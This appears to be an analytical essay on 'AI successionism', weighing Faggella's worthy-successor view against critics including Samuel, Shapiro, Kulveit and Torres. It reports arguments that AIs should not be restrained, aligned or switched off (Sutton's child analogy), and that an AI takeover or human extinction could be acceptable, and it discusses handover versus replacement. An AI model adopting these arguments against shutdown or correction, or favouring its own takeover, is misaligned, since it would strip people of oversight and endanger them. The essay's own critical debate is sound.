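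Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish, and that this was still possible. Faggella called him brave for coming, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. This was a friendly admission that Carson's view is the more common one, but it did not answer Carson. Faggella's *The Trajectory* also has an interview with Carson about competition between the United States and China.

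Faggella then gave the talk about the flame and the torch, to loud applause. Afterward, a couple of dozen people went to a hotel balcony for drinks, where they disagreed with one another. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because developers had trained the AIs on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

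The researcher's argument is much weaker than Faggella's. Human text can survive in a machine that feels nothing, and in that sense the human spirit could also survive in an abandoned library. Faggella brought these people together, but it would be unfair to treat everything they said over cocktails as his position.

Samuel calls the whole subculture "AI successionists" and defines them as people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir. They believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it would therefore be wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values. They would hand over the world to AI even if humans went extinct.

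Faggella fits the beginning and end of this definition, because he thinks a successor could be morally greater than humanity and does not make human survival a condition of wanting one. He fits the middle less well, because he has asked for an international body that would hold back some AI projects.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a better match for the middle. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

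Faggella told the same newspaper something similar, in cruder language. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats his remark that "opposable thumbs" would not be the eternal locus of all moral value until the heat death of the universe. But the comparison of AIs with children is Sutton's, and Faggella's view differs from what it suggests. Parents don't require children to prove themselves worthy before they inherit, so if AIs are our children, any of them might have a claim on the future. Faggella thinks the first strong AI could well be the wrong successor.

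### Value to someone

Samuel mainly objects by asking, "more valuable to whom?" She holds that value is always value to someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

Faggella could accept this if it means only that value requires someone who values things. A conscious successor would meet that condition, since its life would matter to it whether or not any humans were around to approve.

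The objection is more damaging if it means that there is no neutral scale for comparing one being's good with another's. The successor's life would matter to the successor and ours would matter to us, but neither could matter more overall. Faggella needs such a scale because he says the goods beyond humanity are greater than ours, not merely different. Still, few people could accept the objection in this strong form. Most of us think it worse for a dog to suffer for a year than for a minute, and worse for a thousand strangers to suffer than for one, whatever these things mean to us personally.

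Samuel probably doesn't need to go that far. She could accept that a successor's life might be better than ours by some impartial measure and still hold that people may give their own survival extra weight, much as parents may put their own child ahead of a more gifted one. Faggella's argument gives little reason to reject this moderate position.

Faggella's 2025 definition makes his position harder to defend, because it depends on whether "you" would gladly prefer that the successor determine the future, which is already a matter of value to someone. Samuel expects the average person to find the symposium's answers repugnant, and if she is right, most people would not prefer any of the successors proposed. Faggella would then have to change their minds or return to the cosmic vantage point by saying that their preferences don't settle the matter.

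Samuel's position does not require keeping humans as they are. She grants that people will not look the same in a thousand or a million years, and she thinks classical humanism gives us no good way to decide which changes to welcome. The usual "pro-human" response is to value only humans as they currently exist. Samuel quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls this "the naive version of humanism". Samuel also points out that farming reshaped our jaws long before gene editing existed.

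Faggella tends to present the choice as one between going beyond humanity and staying put. Samuel and Vallor also reject staying put, and want people to choose what they become. So they are not the opponents he had in mind when he complained about tying morality forever to human chromosomes. On his matrix, this view would put Samuel nearer to "progression" than to "preservation".

### From better to replacement

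Shapiro, who says he used to believe in replacement, grants Faggella more than the other critics do. He sees no law of physics that makes the human form the peak of intelligence, and he expects machines to surpass people in nearly every capability that matters. But he denies that this implies anything about who should have the universe. He writes that getting from "superior" to "therefore must take over the cosmos" is "a non sequitur from hell".

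He is right that a premise is missing. The simplest candidate is that people ought to bring about the greatest total value, no matter who enjoys it. An essay on superintelligence from Faggella's firm used a standard like this when it ranked a galaxy of blissful machinery among the best outcomes. But applied among humans, the premise has consequences that hardly anyone accepts. It implies that someone with an unusual capacity for joy may move into a gloomier neighbour's house if total happiness would rise.

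A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession* makes a related point by imagining a forest improved by advanced technology, with trees that grow handholds, fireflies to see by at night, no mosquitoes, and wolves and bears that never attack people. The reader says this forest would be "pretty awesome", but that this is no reason to replace all forests with it. Wanting a new kind of thing to exist is different from wanting it to replace what is already there. Much of what attracts people to Faggella's vision, the richer minds and the spread through the galaxy, is a reason to want successors to exist, but not a reason to want them to replace humans.

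In the personal essay *Why I am not a successionist*, the author goes further, preferring a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and the universe ended up with fewer "utils", or units of well-being. But the author agrees that it is worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable.

That exception matters a great deal for Faggella because he forecasts that humans will fade out anyway. If he is right, he and this opponent would recommend much the same thing. They disagree only if people have a real choice, in which case the opponent would keep humanity and Faggella presumably would not.

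Futurism finds a contradiction in views like Faggella's because their supporters treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone but also assume that intelligent, conscious beings have an inherently important role in the universe. These claims don't quite contradict each other, since someone can have an important role and still hand it on. The difficulty is that if conscious beings matter in themselves, so does each person alive now, and not only as a carrier of something that could move elsewhere. Faggella compares humanity to a torch, which is only a carrier. His image invites a complaint that critics have long made about utilitarianism, that it treats people as containers for well-being.

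### Inferior, unworthy and irredeemable

Shapiro's most personal charge is that Faggella's worldview "seems to be rooted in misanthropy". He says the worthy successor argument works only if humanity is inferior, unworthy and irredeemable. These conditions are separate, and Faggella's argument depends on some more than others.

Faggella's case does require that some possible mind could be better than ours, since otherwise there would be nothing to succeed us. But he is comparing us with minds that don't yet exist, and calling them greater doesn't make humans bad, any more than Mozart made other composers bad. Shapiro also describes the supposed superiority as partly a matter of moral purity, while Faggella talks far more about richness of experience and the growth of new powers.

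Shapiro uses "unworthy" to mean undeserving of preservation, respect and dignity, which overstates what Faggella has to believe about people. A government can flood a village to build a reservoir because it thinks the reservoir matters more, without thinking the village worthless. That is less insulting to the villagers, but they still lose their homes, and they could fairly ask who made that judgment and whether they had a say. The same objection applies to acting on Faggella's view, even if he doesn't think people are unworthy in Shapiro's sense.

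The third condition is the weakest, at least if "irredeemable" means morally beyond saving. Faggella's case requires humans to be so limited that even greatly improved ones could not reach the goods he has in mind. If they could, they might become their own worthy successors, and nobody would need to step aside.

Shapiro imagines that some people will use superintelligence to perfect the human form, become "hyper-human", as beautiful and healthy as living gods, and prefer to stay that way. He calls humanity a "metastable attractor state", meaning roughly a condition that things tend to settle into and leave only after a hard push. He more or less admits that this is a guess. It is also hard to reconcile with his own claim that people always want the next improvement, since people who can't be content with a 4K television may not be content with a perfect body either.

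Shapiro's argument from money is also shaky. He says there is no profit in replacing humanity, since everyone wants to survive, and that "No AI God will get investors". But investors can bring about much the same result by paying for better and better workers, each of them profitable. Shapiro raises this possibility himself, as a series of small compromises over generations, and says only that he isn't convinced.

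Faggella's language makes it easy to accuse him of misanthropy. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* classes his "dumb apes" post as misanthropy and nihilism. It also quotes his wish for a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents", a troubling comparison because people generally treat rodents badly. A reader who saw only these lines could reasonably conclude that he despises people. The hope for a gentle exit that he described to Koetsier suggests otherwise, and his harsh wording does not affect the merits of his argument.

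### Who may decide

Kulveit calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but spends most of the essay on why they spread. Kulveit argues that people who build AI while knowing the dangers also want to see themselves as heroes, and that a story in which humanity's replacement is noble eases this conflict. One commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments. The objection is fair, and the explanation also fits Faggella poorly, because he has publicly accused the labs of hiding the danger, which is unlikely to make their staff feel better.

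The essay ends with a short list of more useful counter-arguments, one of which concerns legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so a successor would have to take over by force or trickery, and neither would make the takeover legitimate. Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here.

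The appeal to ancestors is doubtful, since they would have objected to much of modern life. The rest of the objection seems to me the hardest for Faggella to answer, because it would hold even if he were right about everything else. Even if a successor were conscious, kind and a billion times richer in experience, a small group would still have no right to impose it on eight billion people who had said no.

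Faggella's best answer is in the governance essay, where he wanted the global public, not only its leaders, to support any chosen future. This makes consent part of his plan, but he doesn't say there what should happen if the public refuses.

Kulveit also accuses successionists of a motte and bailey, in which they defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable when challenged, then return to the bold claim that whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it will be good. Faggella mostly doesn't do this, since he says outright that the likely kind may be bad. Kulveit partly accepts the modest claim, allowing that a much wiser humanity might decide on a handover after reflection.

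### Whether a successor would keep us

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a different criticism in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Torres complains that the term "AI successionism" has caught on, with Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström both writing about it, and that it makes a broad outlook look like a small sect. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our species. They want to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, whereas successionists would build separate minds that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

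Torres takes the examples from people better known than Faggella. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for merging with machines and signed up to have his brain digitised. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, so calling such views "pro-extinctionist" depends on a prediction about where they lead.

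Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans and ordinary humans would live side by side, from a "replacement view", on which posthumans would take humans' place. Torres argues that coexistence would soon give way to replacement, because humans would be useless to the ruling posthumans and would go on using resources that the posthumans could put to better use.

Torres and Faggella largely agree that humans would fade in a world run by greater minds. Torres concludes that nobody should build such minds, while Faggella concludes that people should make sure they are good ones.

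The shared prediction is less secure than either suggests, because a successor would give up very little by keeping humans alive. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so leaving us the Sun would mean giving up about one part in 100 billion of the total. Nearly all the value Faggella hopes for is therefore possible without human extinction, and a successor that cared even slightly about humans could leave them alone.

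A strict maximiser would not spare humanity. Suppose it could get a billion times as much value out of our solar system as we do. Removing us would raise the galaxy's total by only about one part in 100 billion, but a strict maximiser takes every gain. This is a problem for Faggella because, if maximising total value justifies replacing humanity, a successor that followed the same rule would have no reason to spare the people who built it. The temporary simulated bliss he described to Koetsier is roughly what one would expect from such a mind. He could avoid this problem by making tolerance of weaker beings part of what "worthy" means.

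Succession, in which AI replaces humanity, is easy to confuse with handover, in which AI takes control but people may survive. Torres, in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), distinguishes them as replacement and disempowerment, after Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader" and many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a big AI lab told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. He was resigned to a handover and feared extinction, so he is a poor example of a successionist. Faggella's proposal includes a handover by definition, since the successor is to determine the future, and he separately forecasts human extinction. A handover might be justified by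 how well the AI governs people, but a succession has to be justified by the worth of the AI's own existence.

### Faggella and the label

Faggella does not seem to have replied in print to Samuel, Shapiro or Torres. The nearest thing to a reply is a podcast interview, *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), recorded on 7 January, before any of them had published. Wright asked Faggella whether he was a "successionist", and they discussed this for about six minutes. The published outline includes the question but not Faggella's answer. It also lists a discussion of succession scenarios to avoid, which fits his view that some successors would be terrible, and a comparison of successionism with accelerationism.

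The label is mostly fair on Samuel's definition, as long as readers don't take it to mean that Faggella welcomes any AI that wins. It fits Torres's narrower definition less well, because Faggella wants a posthuman mind but has not insisted that it be unrelated to us. His remarks to Koetsier about brain-computer interfaces and merging leave open the possibility of a human connection.

His earlier remarks also suggest what he would say about extinction. On a podcast that Sutner reported on, he said the bigger question was how humans fade out: "Is it friendly? Is it bad?" He thus treats the fading as almost settled and makes the moral question how it happens. Samuel and Shapiro would not accept this, because they think people can still refuse.

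Faggella could accept Shapiro's hyper-humans without giving up much. In his remark about opposable thumbs, he denies only that all value and volition will stay with the human form forever. Beautiful, healthy, nearly immortal people might live for a million years while something else made the important decisions and had most of the experience in the universe. If he would be content with that, human extinction is not part of what he wants, and he could say so much more plainly than he has.
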